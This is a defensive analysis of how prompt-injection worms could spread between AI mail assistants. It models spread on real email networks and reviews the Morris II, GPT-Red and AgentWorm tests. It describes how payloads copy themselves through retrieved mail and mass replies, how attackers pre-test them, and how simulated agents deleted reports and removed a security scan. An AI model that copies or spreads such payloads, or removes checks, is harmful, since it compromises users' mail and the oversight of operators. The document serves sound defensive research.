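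The best direct measurement of forwarding delays comes from a marketing campaign. *Information diffusion epidemics in social networks* (Iribarren and Moro, 2007) tracked an offer that rewarded newsletter subscribers in 11 European countries for recommending it to friends by email. The offer reached 31,183 people, of whom 7,153 started chains of recommendations. Only 8.79% of those who received a recommendation passed it on, to an average of 2.96 people each. Each recipient therefore produced about 0.26 new recipients on average, and every chain died out.

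People who forwarded the offer took 1.5 days on average, with a standard deviation of 5.5 days, and the slowest took 69 days. The delays fitted a log-normal distribution whose median is only about 4.3 hours. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, mentions similar results for the time people take to repeat messages on Twitter.

Iribarren and Moro calculated that such uneven delays have opposite effects on either side of the threshold:

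- Below it, the slowest people keep the message alive. With 10,000 starting points, the campaign would last about a year, compared with 17 days if the delays were exponential with the same average.
- Above it, the quickest people set the pace. If each recipient produced two new ones, the number would double about every 5 hours, compared with 25 hours for exponential delays.

The delays were measured, and the model reproduced the campaign's slow decline well. The fast growth above the threshold was calculated rather than observed, because none of the campaigns crossed the threshold.

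### Contacts and hubs that change

Any log also describes a network that has since changed. Kossinets and Watts, in *Empirical Analysis of an Evolving Social Network* (2006), followed 43,553 students, faculty and staff at a large university for a year. Individual relationships changed constantly while the properties of the whole network stayed remarkably stable, according to Science News' *College Friendships and Social Networks*. Last term's averages may therefore still be useful, but lecture slides from the University of Michigan note that the study left out messages with more than four recipients. It therefore provides little evidence about the stability of the largest hubs.

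Braha and Bar-Yam (2006), in *From Centrality to Temporary Fame*, studied hubs by dividing the Kiel log into daily networks. Each day had hubs, but they were often different addresses. On average, only 27% of the 1,000 best-connected addresses on one day were also in the top 1,000 on another. A weekday's top 1,000 shared 41% of its addresses with the top 1,000 for the whole period. On a typical day, the top addresses for the whole period ranked only around the middle. *A dynamic model of time-dependent complex networks* (2009) points out that preferential attachment cannot explain hubs that form and vanish within a day.

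Braha and Bar-Yam overstate the turnover when they conclude that a person's role in the network changes dramatically from day to day. Random lists would share less than 2% of their addresses, so an overlap of 27% shows considerable persistence. The log also has only about 4,000 messages a day, so addresses near the bottom of a daily top 1,000 can have had only a few contacts that day, and one extra email could put a different address on the list. The turnover among the largest hubs may be lower. Turnover still matters for defence, because a list of accounts to protect can go out of date.

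At 4,000 messages a day, the average address has at most 0.14 contacts on any one day, compared with 2.88 over the whole log. If a payload travels only in ordinary mail and staff delete it within a day, it could spread along very few of the links in the summed graph.

Over several years, people's habits are more stable than their individual contacts. Godoy-Lorite and colleagues tried to predict how much mail a pair of colleagues would exchange the following year, and a machine-learning method did no better than assuming average growth for everyone. Yet the distribution of messages per pair hardly changed in four years. Most users (58%) also exchanged more than three quarters of their mail with contacts from the year before, while 17% exchanged more than half with new contacts. These figures cover only pairs with at least 12 messages a year. They are compatible with the rapid turnover at Kiel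 because two colleagues can stay in contact for years and still be unconnected in most daily networks.

### Removing the human delay

None of these studies measured a mail assistant, so applying their results to one is inference. The main question is which human delays the assistant removes. Barabási, Goh and Vazquez answer criticism of the priority model in *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics"*. They distinguish the time a message waits for a reply after it arrives from the time it waits after the user first sees it. An assistant that reads and answers mail on arrival removes both delays. One that acts only when asked still waits for the user to open the mailbox, although it may shorten the time it takes to write a reply.

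Suppose a payload starts in one account at nine on a Monday, and every account it infects passes it on. An account is in the fifth generation if the payload reaches it in five steps.

| How the assistant works | Time per step | Time to fifth generation | Source of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and sends on arrival | 1 minute | 5 minutes | Assumed |
| Acts when asked, at nine each working day | 1 working day | 7 days, with a weekend | Assumed |
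| Acts when asked, after the delays in the forwarding experiment | 1.5 days on average | 7.5 days on average | Measured for people |

The last row describes a single chain chosen at random, but an outbreak has many chains and the quickest arrive first. Five steps at the median delay of 4.3 hours take about 21 hours. If each infected account infects two others, the number of new infections grows 32-fold over five generations. At the growth rate Iribarren and Moro calculated, that increase takes about 24 hours. The human delay therefore gives responders about a day, whereas they would have minutes if assistants acted on messages as they arrived.

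The one-minute figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because some assistants may process mail in batches and some providers limit how fast an account can send. Zou and colleagues ignored delivery time in their worm simulations because it is much shorter than the time between people's checks of their email. An assistant that acts on mail as it arrives doesn't have that wait, so its only delays are delivery and processing.

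Fast spread requires quick sending as well as quick reading, however. The 7.5-day median that Kossinets and colleagues found already assumes that everyone reads each message the moment it arrives, so all of the delay comes from waiting for somebody to write to the next person. A payload that can only add itself to mail the user is sending would therefore spread slowly even if the assistant read everything at once. It spreads in minutes only if the assistant can start new messages or answer mail by itself. Requiring a person to approve each message brings back the human delay, even if that person doesn't notice the payload.

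Delay changes the threshold if staff delete copies before anyone acts on them, but not if every copy stays in the mailbox until somebody does. On the forwarding experiment's fitted curve, about a quarter of those who pass a message on do so within an hour. Deleting each copy an hour after it arrives would therefore cut the pass-on probability by about three quarters among people with those habits, but it would not stop an assistant that acted in the first minute. If an assistant searches old mail, a forgotten copy could become active months later.

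Many organisations will have a mixture of the two kinds. In a network with URV's branching factor of 17.4 and a pass-on probability of 10%, each infection produces 1.74 more. If half the accounts, chosen at random, are "fast" because they have assistants that act on arrival, each infected fast account infects only 0.87 other fast accounts. A burst that starts in one fast account would infect about eight of them on average, including the first, and then have to wait for a person to act. If more than 57% of accounts were fast, they could sustain an outbreak by themselves. Rapid spread depends on the local share of fast accounts, so giving the assistant to one whole department at a time could allow it there while the company-wide share was still low.

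## Estimating how often a language-model assistant passes a payload on

If the spreading threshold is 6%, payloads can spread when assistants pass on 10% of them but tend to die out when assistants pass on only 1%. Experiments have measured parts of this rate, but under conditions that differ from each other and from an ordinary mailbox. The assessor therefore has to break the rate into factors and check which ones each experiment covers.

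### Four factors

An account counts as infected once its assistant has sent a copy of the payload. After a copy reaches one of that account's contacts, four things have to happen before the contact is infected too.

| Factor | What has to happen | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The contact has an assistant that works on their mail | Who has the product and which features are on |
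| Exposure | The assistant reads or retrieves the message while the payload still works | Whether it acts on arrival or searches old mail |
| Compliance | The model follows the text and puts a usable copy in an outgoing message | The model and the payload |
| Release | The message leaves without a person or a filter stopping it | Approval rules and how carefully people read drafts |

The pass-on probability is the product of the four factors, provided the assessor measures each one only among the cases that got past those above it. Illustrative values of 40% coverage, 50% exposure, 20% compliance and 50% release give a probability of 2%. Halving any factor halves the result, so an operator can lower the probability without changing the model. OpenAI takes a similar view in *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, which compares an agent to a customer-support worker whom some customers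 will inevitably mislead, and recommends limiting what the agent can do.

An estimate can easily include a factor twice or omit one. Most benchmarks put the hostile text directly in front of the model, which sets coverage and exposure to 100%. Their results give some evidence about compliance but usually none about whether a person would have allowed the message to be sent.

Coverage is probably changing fastest. Miessler argued in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (August 2026) that attackers may already have lists of targets and be waiting until enough people have AI reading their mail. The claim about attackers is speculative, but the reasoning about coverage is sound, because a payload sent to contacts without assistants goes no further.

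### Replies, forwards and mail to every contact

The four factors apply to each copy that arrives. The number of copies sent and their recipients depend on what the payload gets the assistant to do.

A payload that can spread only through replies to the message it arrived in has a branching factor of zero, even if every model follows its instructions, because the sender is already infected. A reply to all just sends a second copy to the people who received the original message, unless somebody has since added new accounts to the thread.

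Second copies sent to the same people can still keep a payload spreading. Suppose a message goes to 60 colleagues who all have assistants, and each copy has an independent 3% chance of success. The original message causes 1.8 infections on average, and each infected account's reply-all causes nearly as many more. The payload could spread through the thread but not beyond it. If only 40% of the colleagues have assistants, the average falls to 0.7 and the payload soon dies out.

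An assistant that retrieves stored mail can include a payload from one message in its reply to another. If Ana's mailbox holds a payload from Dina and Ben writes to Ana about something similar, the assistant may retrieve Dina's message while drafting the answer to Ben. An ordinary reply to one person can then carry the payload to somebody new.

The table compares these rules for an account with 16 further contacts, where 40% of contacts have assistants and each copy that reaches an assistant has a 20% chance of succeeding.

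| What the assistant sends | New accounts that receive a copy | Expected new infections |
|---|---|---|
| A reply to the message with the payload | 0 | 0 |
| A forward to two contacts | 2 | 0.16 |
| A message to every contact | 16 | 1.28 |
| A post to a list of 500 members | 500 | 40 |

If each assistant sends the payload to a fixed number of recipients, such as two, a hub with 1,000 contacts sends no more copies than any other account, though it still receives more. The full branching factor applies only if the payload can reach every contact, so for many products it is a worst case.

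### The Morris II experiments

The most detailed tests on email used a self-copying prompt called Morris II, named after the Internet worm of 1988. The first version of the study, whose abstract Schneier reproduces in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, demonstrated spamming and the theft of personal data. The revised version, *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024), measured how often the prompt got through each stage.

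The researchers built their own mail assistant, which retrieved stored messages and gave them to a language model as background for each email it wrote. They set up a mailbox for each of 20 randomly chosen Enron employees, with 50 received messages, 50 sent messages and one message carrying the payload. The assistant wrote new emails from a subject line, expanded drafts and answered incoming mail, with 1,000 trials of each task.

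When the assistant retrieved 20 messages at a time, about 20% of the replies and expanded drafts contained both a complete copy of the payload and private data from the mailbox. The rate was lower for emails written from a subject line, because the assistant retrieved the payload less often. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm would reach a new user about once every five emails.

In some ways, 20% underestimates the pass-on probability. The researchers counted only exact copies, although an altered copy might also have worked. They also counted only drafts that leaked data, but a payload can spread without leaking any.

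Other features of the experiment make 20% too high an estimate, and they probably matter more. The assistant retrieved 20 messages from a mailbox of 100, so it would have retrieved even an average message 20% of the time. If it retrieved 20 messages from a mailbox of 10,000, that rate would fall to 0.2%. Retrieval can also vary widely between versions of the payload message. In a separate test, where the assistant would have retrieved an average message 70% of the time, it retrieved one version 77.1% of the time and another only 19.5%.

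The experiment also does not cover whether the draft is sent. The payload influenced only the draft's text, and the user or the mail program chose the recipient. Both the copied instructions and the leaked data were visible in the draft. Cohen and colleagues note that attackers might hide the instructions, but that a person checking the draft could still see the leaked data. They did not test how many people would notice it.

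The researchers also passed the payload through 20 accounts in a row, using 50 random orderings of the 20 employees and giving each output to the next person. They always placed the payload among the retrieved messages, so this test measures only whether the text survives repeated copying. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, more than 90% of copies still worked up to the eleventh account, and between 40% and 80% still worked at the twentieth, depending on how many messages the model read. With ten messages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept nearly all copies intact throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had 64% left at the end. Even 64% after 20 steps is an average loss of only about 2% per step, so damage to the text would do little to stop such a payload.

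These chains do not show how an outbreak would spread through Enron. Morris II used the text of Enron's mail but ordered the accounts without regard to who wrote to whom, and each account passed the payload to exactly one other, so the payload could not branch. *AgentWorm* does not show this either, because its projection gives every agent the same number of contacts. The missing experiment would keep the mailboxes and have each account send the payload to the employee's real contacts.

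Cohen and colleagues also tested a filter that compares each draft with the messages the assistant used and warns the user if the draft is too similar to them. It caught every payload in their main test and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of harmless drafts. It was less accurate on a different set of emails, and they did not test it against attackers who knew about it. Someone who approves 40 drafts a day would see a false alarm roughly every other day and could start to ignore the warning.

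### Tests by OpenAI and others

OpenAI's GPT-Red model searches for prompt injections that work on the company's other models. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 25 September 2026, in a post titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist", that this work had produced text that agents copied into their own output. The finding dated from June.

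In the email example, a user asked an agent to answer a message, and the agent's reply contained the payload. Other agents copied payloads into files and code comments. One deleted a folder of reports first, and another removed a security scan from a build script. In a test on the workplace chat service Slack, an agent followed a chain of messages and then reposted the injected text. All of this happened in simulations. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that the agents in the email and file tests ran on a model based on GPT-5.4-mini, and the one in the Slack test ran on GPT-5.5.

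The examples show that current kinds of agents can copy a payload, but not how often they do. As Cross points out, each example involves a single agent, with no second agent to act on the copy. The email reply would have gone back to the sender. Many mail programs add the whole thread below a reply, in which case a copy leaves the account even if the model ignores the payload, though only to people on the thread. An assessor should therefore check how the mail program quotes earlier messages.

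TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates for indirect injections, which are hostile text in emails, web pages, files or other material that the agent reads. The rates for the three versions of GPT-5.6 are 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. Using the direct-attack rate for a mail assistant would underestimate compliance by a factor of about 75.

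*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviews earlier tests and shows that rates for other systems vary far more. In one test, the US standards agency NIST recorded how often hostile text led agents to try to send phishing messages. This is close to what a payload needs, because the agent has to message somebody else. *AgentWorm* tested the full infection cycle on OpenClaw, an agent framework with access to files and a command line.

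| Test | What counted as a success | Rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris II, replies and expanded drafts | Exact copy and leaked data in the draft | about 20% | Cohen and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6, indirect injections | Attacker's goal in a test environment | 2.9% to 3.8% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, average | Attempt to send phishing | 3% | Matsuoka |
| gpt-oss | Attempt to send phishing | 48% | Matsuoka |
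| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Attempt to send phishing | 48% | Matsuoka |
| *AgentWorm*, 2,250 trials | Full cycle of infection | 63% | Matsuoka |

The two open-weight models, gpt-oss and DeepSeek R1-0528, tried to send phishing emails 16 times as often as the other models on average. NIST counted attempts even if the tools blocked them, so all these rates would be lower if only emails that were actually sent counted. But nobody adapted the attacks to each model, and doing so would raise the rates.

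The 63% figure for *AgentWorm* is a poor guide to mail assistants, because the attack could write itself into an agent's start-up file and survive a restart. When it relied on language alone, it lasted about three steps on average in tests that stopped after five. The attack never completed the full cycle when agents ran in a temporary sandbox, while the most specific written warning to the model only cut the success rate from 65% to 37%.

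Vendors have released newer models since these tests, and a mail product may not use the latest one. The assessor should find out which model the product runs and use rates for that version.

### Spread outside tests

OpenAI had seen no sign of self-copying injections in real security incidents by late September 2026, according to CBINEWS. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and concluded that Morris II shows such a worm is feasible, but not that one has spread through public email.

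Some incidents come close to a self-spreading outbreak. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that the security company Radware found a flaw in ChatGPT's connections to email and other services that could have allowed worm-like spread. This was a demonstration by researchers, and OpenAI patched the flaw in December 2025. Malicious add-ons for agents also exist in public. Matsuoka cites a study that confirmed 157 among 98,380 add-ons, none of them part of a self-spreading outbreak.

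The lack of known outbreaks is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. With a branching factor of 16 and 20% compliance, an outbreak needs about 31% coverage, even if the assistants read everything and nobody checks the drafts. If coverage has been below that in most organisations, we can infer little from the absence of outbreaks about what would happen at higher coverage.

### Combining the rates with the graph

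The illustration below uses the branching factor of 16 estimated for the university's address books. It assumes that 40% of accounts, chosen at random, have assistants, that every assistant reads the message, that nobody stops a copy, and that each infected account writes to all its contacts. Compliance is either 3%, similar to the rates for GPT-5.6, or 20%, similar to the rate for Morris II. Each infection then causes

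16 × 0.40 × 0.03 = 0.19 or 16 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 1.28

further infections on average.

At a pass-on rate of 3%, five infections produce about one more, so the outbreak dies out. If it started from a hub with 500 contacts, it would infect about seven other accounts on average before dying out. Even if every account had an assistant, each infection would produce only 0.48 more on average, and the outbreak would still die out.

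At 20%, the number of new infections grows by 28% with each step, and after ten steps it is about 12 times the starting number. But if the people who approve drafts caught more than 22% of the copies, each infection would cause fewer than one new infection on average.

The same assistant can be safe in one organisation and unsafe in another. The next table keeps 40% coverage and changes only the network.

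| Graph | Branching factor | New infections at 3% | New infections at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| University address books | 16 | 0.19 | 1.3 |
| URV | 17.4 | 0.21 | 1.4 |
| Kiel | 57 | 0.68 | 4.6 |
| Enron, common version | 115 | 1.4 | 9.2 |

In the Enron network, even 3% compliance would be just enough for a large outbreak, because the pass-on probability would be 0.40 × 0.03 = 1.2% and the simulated threshold is 1.1%. The two figures are too close to be conclusive, particularly because missing assistants raise the threshold more than failed messages do. But they show that 3% compliance is not low enough to rule out a large outbreak in every network.

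*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a 2026 paper on financial agents, is more pessimistic. It notes that defences reduce the success rate at each step without bringing it to zero, and that the spreading threshold on scale-free networks falls towards zero. However, the threshold reaches zero only in an infinite network, so an imperfect defence can be good enough in a real mail system. The paper also warns that attackers who adapted to 12 published defences got past most of them more than 90% of the time, which is a harder problem to answer.

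A perfect defence is unlikely. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved (Nolan, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025).

### Why a benchmark rate can mislead

The result of 0.19 assumes that any given copy has a 3% chance of succeeding. But a benchmark rate is an average over many different attacks, whereas an outbreak consists of copies of a single attack chosen by the attacker.

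Suppose that 5% of payloads succeed 60% of the time and the others never do. The average success rate is 3%. But a payload that has already infected one account must be among the 5%, so it has a 60% chance with the next account that uses the same model. In the illustration, each infection would then cause 16 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 3.8 others, 20 times the original estimate. If *q* is the success rate of a payload, the average rate for payloads that have succeeded once is

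⟨*q*²⟩/⟨*q*⟩,

where the angle brackets mean an average over all payloads. This is the formula for the average degree at the end of a link, with strong payloads in the place of hubs.

The published average for GPT-5.6 cannot show whether its failures follow this pattern. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) averages the attack success rate over all of GPT-Red's attempts on environments held back from training. A model that occasionally fails against every attack could therefore have the same score as one that almost always fails against a few. The second model would be much more dangerous in a mail system.

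Attackers can also practise on a copy of the system they plan to attack. In a test that OpenAI describes, GPT-Red developed its attacks on a simulated version of an AI-run vending machine, then used them on the real one and achieved all three of its goals. Someone with their own copy of a mail product could test payloads on it and send victims only the ones that work. If each payload had an independent 3% chance of working reliably, an attacker who tried 100 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that does.

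The strength of the attacker also affects the measured rate. In one set of tests against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. However, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is poor at attacks that take several exchanges and limited in those that use images. Email threads often contain several exchanges, so a low success rate for GPT-Red may not apply to attacks carried out over a thread.

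A reported success rate can refer to one attempt or several, so it is important to check which. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 falls for targeted attacks "more than three times out of ten attempts". If this is the rate per attempt, compliance is about 30%. If it means that 30% of attackers succeed at least once in ten independent attempts, compliance is about 3.5% per attempt. In the illustration, the first reading gives 1.9 new infections and the second gives 0.22.

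A benchmark rate for single attempts also does not account for repeated messages. Repeated copies make the model more likely to pass the payload on only if its response can vary from copy to copy. Some variation is likely when the model retrieves old messages, because each new email may be about a different subject and bring up different ones.

### Accounts that share a model

An organisation usually buys one assistant for everybody, so its accounts run the same model with the same standing instructions. A payload that works on one employee's assistant will probably work on the others too, though they may still react differently because their mailboxes and settings differ.

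When assistants fail on the same payloads, the kind of risk changes more than the average number of infections. In the illustration with 20% compliance, if each assistant fails independently, every payload causes an average of 1.28 new infections per account. If instead one payload in five works on every assistant and the others work on none, the average is the same, but four payloads in five do not spread and the fifth causes 6.4 new infections per account. An assessor who looks only at the average would see a slight risk of slow growth and miss the real danger, which is an occasional outbreak that grows very fast.

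Using two different models would help if the same payload did not work on both. If half the assistants ran on each model, only 20% of accounts would be vulnerable to a payload that worked on one of them. In the 1.28 case, each infection would then cause 0.64 others, and the payload would stop spreading. A payload that succeeded 60% of the time would still spread, because each infection would cause 1.9 others. Morris II worked on all four models that Cohen and colleagues tried, so the assessor cannot assume that a second vendor's model will resist a payload that works on the first.

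One advantage of sharing a model is that a single fix protects everyone. Once a vendor blocks a payload, copies that remain in old mail stop working in every account, as long as the fix also covers slightly altered versions. After an email worm, by contrast, each computer needed its own clean-up.

The most useful figure is therefore the success rate of the strongest payloads against the installed product. The assessor can estimate it by sending harmless test instructions to an isolated copy of the system, with mailboxes of realistic size, and recording results separately for each text. With a branching factor of 16 and 40% coverage, the success rate must stay below about 16%. If a text fails in all of 18 independent trials, the assessor can be 95% confident that its success rate is below that limit. With Enron's branching factor of 115 and the same coverage, the limit is about 2.2%, and the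 assessor needs about 140 trials without a success for the same confidence. An untested text could still have a higher success rate.

### Coverage among the hubs

The illustration assumes that a randomly chosen 40% of accounts have a language-model assistant, but organisations do not assign these assistants at random. They may well start with managers, their secretaries and the help desk, who handle the most mail and are often hubs.

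Spread depends on how much of the branching factor the covered accounts contribute. In the firm of eight, each person contributes their degree multiplied by their degree minus one, divided by 18, the total number of link ends. Ana contributes 5 × 4/18 = 1.11 of the total of 1.89, and the other seven people together contribute 0.78. In a large network with the same mix of degrees and a payload that always succeeds, each infection would cause 1.11 others on average if only the people like Ana had assistants (12.5% coverage), but only 0.78 if everyone except them had one (87.5% coverage).

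Suppose hubs make up 5% of accounts in the network with a branching factor of 16 and contribute 60% of that branching factor, about the same share as Ana contributes. Total coverage stays at 40% in each row.

| Who has an assistant | Branching factor among covered accounts | New infections at 3% | New infections at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hubs, 42% of other accounts | 2.7 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| 40% of both groups | 6.4 | 0.19 | 1.28 |
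| All hubs, 37% of other accounts | 12.0 | 0.36 | 2.4 |

The same number of assistants can therefore keep an outbreak well below the threshold or push it far above, depending on who has them. The assessor most needs to know who the users are, and an organisation that reports only how many licences it has bought leaves this out.

The calculation assumes that hubs and other accounts are linked at random. If hubs write mainly to each other, giving them assistants is even riskier, because a payload can circulate among them without passing through accounts that lack one.

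Groups with different coverage also need a joint calculation. Suppose each infected account in sales causes 0.6 infections in sales and 0.5 in support, and each infected account in support causes 0.6 in support and 0.5 in sales. Either department would be safe alone, but each infection causes 1.1 in total. Matsuoka gives an artificial example with two classes of agents, where the spread within each class is also below one but the combined figure is 1.092. Isolating the agents from outside input and restricting what they store lowers it to 0.381. When groups are unequal, the assessor should make a table of the number of infections that each group causes in each group, including its own, and calculate the table's largest eigenvalue, which must be below one for an outbreak to die out.

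## Choosing which accounts to protect

To protect an account, an operator can filter its incoming mail more strictly or have a person approve whatever its assistant sends. Approval can stop a payload from spreading beyond the account, but it does not keep the payload out. If the protection never fails, it removes the account's contribution to the branching factor. In the small firm, protecting Ana lowers the branching factor by 59%, while protecting Dina, whose only contact is Ana, does not change it.

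### Random and targeted protection

Newman and colleagues compared random and targeted protection on their address-book graph, again assuming a virus that never fails to infect. They removed users who could start a large outbreak, either at random or in order of address-book size. Random removal barely reduced the largest possible outbreak, which was 54% of users before any removals. Targeted removal shrank it steeply, almost to nothing once about 10% had been removed. They considered the usual distribution of antivirus software roughly equivalent to random protection, so they expected it to do little against an epidemic.

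In that network, 10% is about 1,700 accounts, more than a third of those with an address book. The 2002 paper described targeting as promising, but two years later Balthrop and colleagues judged 10% probably too high for an effective strategy. They also reported that, based on four months of email traffic in a corporate department, an operator would have to protect about 87% of accounts there.

Both figures describe an infection that always succeeds. A payload that often fails requires much less protection, because the operator only has to bring the number of new infections per infected account below one. If *p* is the pass-on probability and *b* the branching factor, random protection has to cover a share 1 − 1/(*pb*) of accounts. For targeted protection, the operator adds up the accounts' contributions to the branching factor, starting with the smallest degree, until the total reaches 1/*p*,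 and then protects every account above that point. An exponential degree distribution with URV's scale gives these shares:

| Pass-on probability | Share to protect, chosen at random | Share to protect, most contacts first |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94% | 40% |
| 50% | 89% | 29% |
| 20% | 71% | 15% |
| 10% | 43% | 5% |

Protecting accounts at random is therefore inefficient, but it still helps against a weak payload. It fails completely only in the infinite scale-free networks that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied, where every node would need protection to stop the spread.

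The benefit of targeting the most connected accounts depends on how unequal the degrees are. Zou and colleagues removed the most connected nodes from artificial networks with 100,000 nodes and an average degree of 8. The power-law networks broke into fragments once 29% of nodes were gone. The random networks held together until 68% were gone, and the small-world networks lasted slightly longer. Removing the top 5% of nodes removed 55.5% of the links in the power-law networks, but less than 20% in the other two.

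Even so, 97.5% of the remaining nodes in the power-law networks were still connected to each other, so a payload that always succeeded could reach nearly all of them, though by fewer and longer paths. When the researchers simulated their email worm, protecting the top 5% slowed it considerably on the power-law network but had little effect on the others.

Gao, Liu and Zhong (2010), in *Network immunization and virus propagation in email networks*, ran similar simulations on two real email graphs. Simulated users opened an infected attachment about half the time, and each outbreak began with two random accounts. The Enron graph they used has 1,238 addresses.

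| Accounts protected | Infected at Enron | Infected at URV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,037 | 1,075 |
| Random 5% | 822 | not tested |
| 5% with most contacts | 19 | 995 |
| 10% with most contacts | 17 | 886 |
| 30% with most contacts | 14 | 250 |

Protecting the most connected 5% of accounts almost ended the outbreak at Enron but hardly affected the one at URV. The difference arises because, according to the published degree totals, these accounts hold 47% of all link ends in the Enron graph but only 17% in the URV graph. The URV graph leaves out announcements and the hubs they create, so its result is too pessimistic for a system that has them.

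When the researchers also started outbreaks at the two accounts with the most contacts, protecting 5% of the Enron accounts left 396 infected instead of 19. The protected accounts had fewer contacts in total than before, so the two infected hubs were evidently not among them. The test does not separate the effect of starting at a hub from the effect of leaving it unprotected, but it suggests that omitting even two large hubs from the list can lead to many more infections.

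### Choosing accounts without the full graph

An operator with a complete log can rank accounts by degree. This may be impossible if several organisations run the mail system together or privacy rules restrict the log. In *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham proposed a method that needs no ranking, in which the operator picks an account at random, picks one of its contacts at random, and protects that contact.

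The method works because of the friendship paradox. In the firm of eight, a randomly chosen person has a one in eight chance of being Ana, but a random contact of that person has a 42% chance. This is because Dina and Eli can name only Ana, Ben and Carl each name her half the time, and Fay names her a third of the time. For power-law networks with exponents between 2 and 3, Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham calculated that protecting about 25% of nodes in this way would stop an infection that always spreads from an infected node to its unprotected contacts, whereas random protection would have to cover nearly all nodes. Protecting only nodes that are named at least twice further lowers the share that needs protection.

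In *Improving immunization strategies*, Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues (2007) asked each randomly chosen person for a contact with at least seven links, instead of any contact. This cut the share of people they had to protect from about 26% to about 6%, close to the result of ranking everyone by degree. A minimum of four links still kept the share below 10%. Asking for each person's best-connected contact can fail, however, because almost everyone names the same few hubs and the method never reaches enough other accounts. These results come from an online community with a power-law exponent of about 2.4, so the gain would probably be smaller in a network like URV's.

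In the Enron simulations, protecting random contacts left 187 people infected, compared with 822 under random protection and 19 under ranking by degree. The method would also be hard to apply to the Kiel log, where nearly all links involve outside addresses, because a student's random contact would nearly always be someone whose account the university could not protect. The operator can detect this problem by counting how many of the chosen contacts are outside addresses, lists or automatic senders, and should choose only from accounts the organisation controls.

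### Accounts that link communities

Protecting only the hubs may miss an account with few contacts that joins two otherwise separate groups. At Enron, a list of the top 5% of accounts by degree would have left out the president's assistant, who was on more shortest paths than anyone else.

Salathé and Jones (2010), in *Dynamics and Control of Diseases in Networks with Community Structure*, compared protecting people by degree with protecting them by betweenness, the number of shortest paths through a node. Betweenness worked better when communities were strong and there was only enough vaccine for a few people. A measure based on random walks, which also counts longer routes, worked even better.

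They also devised a way to find such links without the full graph. It follows a random path from contact to contact until it reaches someone who knows no more than one of the people already visited. That person probably belongs to a new community. *An Efficient Immunization Strategy for Community Networks* (Gong, Tang and colleagues, 2013) extended the search to find people with many links to other communities. On Facebook networks from five universities, this version usually did better than both the original search and the random-contact method, and it still worked after links were added or deleted at random.

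These methods may help less in email, for two reasons. The artificial networks of Salathé and Jones varied little in degree, which left few hubs for the degree method to find. Salathé and Jones also describe a modularity of about 0.76 as medium and 0.9 as strong, whereas company email in *Dynamic Silos* typically had values around 0.7. At the other extreme, above about 0.95, outbreaks rarely leave the community they start in, so protecting the links between communities is wasted effort.

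In simulations by Gao and colleagues on real email networks, the advantage of choosing accounts by betweenness rather than degree varied. At Enron, betweenness left 14 accounts infected and degree left 19. At URV, the two methods gave almost the same result when 5% of accounts were protected, but at 30% betweenness left 59 infected and degree left 250. The benefit at URV appeared at high coverage, the reverse of what Salathé and Jones found. The likely reason is that the simulated worm at URV was so far above its threshold that protecting any 5% of accounts could do little.

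An assessor can test a list of linking accounts by simulating outbreaks inside one department and counting how many spread beyond it when those accounts are protected. If protecting them hardly reduces that number, the communities have other connections, such as a company-wide mailing list or a supplier who writes to both groups.

### Changing hubs, lists and missing contacts

All these methods use past mail to choose which accounts to protect, but hubs can change from day to day, as they did at Kiel. Lee, Rocha and colleagues (2010) tested how well past mail guides this choice in *Exploiting temporal network structures of human interaction to effectively immunize populations*, using the internal mail of 3,188 university accounts. They used the first three quarters of the messages to choose accounts and simulated outbreaks on the remaining quarter.

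Asking people for a frequent contact worked better than asking for a random one. Asking for the most recent contact worked worse in email, although it was the best method for the three other kinds of contact studied, including hospital patients sharing a ward. The study attributes this difference to the steadiness of email, where 48% of users were active in both the first and the last 5% of the messages. For email, a log of several months is therefore a better basis for choosing accounts than last week's mail.

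An operator can repeat the test by choosing accounts from one month's log and calculating how much protecting them would lower the branching factor in the next month. If the reduction is much smaller than in the first month, the hubs have changed. Comparing the lists of accounts chosen in each month is less informative, because the lowest-ranked accounts change easily.

Mailing lists cause a different failure. If everyone in the small firm can post to a list of all eight people, protecting Ana lowers the branching factor only from 6 to 5.25, because she is no longer a hub. Requiring approval for posts to the list brings the branching factor back to 1.89 without protecting any individual account. A list can show up in the log as hundreds of deliveries within seconds, or as an address that receives mail from many people and sends none. A shared mailbox is easier to overlook because it both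 sends and receives, but one clue is that it rarely belongs to one named employee. If an assistant answers its mail, the mailbox needs protection like any other hub.

Missing contacts can also cause the wrong accounts to be ranked highest. In *Immunization strategies in networks with missing data*, Rosenblatt, Smith and colleagues (2020) deleted random nodes from artificial social networks, used the remaining data to choose which nodes to protect, and simulated outbreaks on the complete network. Choosing by degree worked best in most cases, and methods based on random contacts did better only when a very large part of the data was missing.

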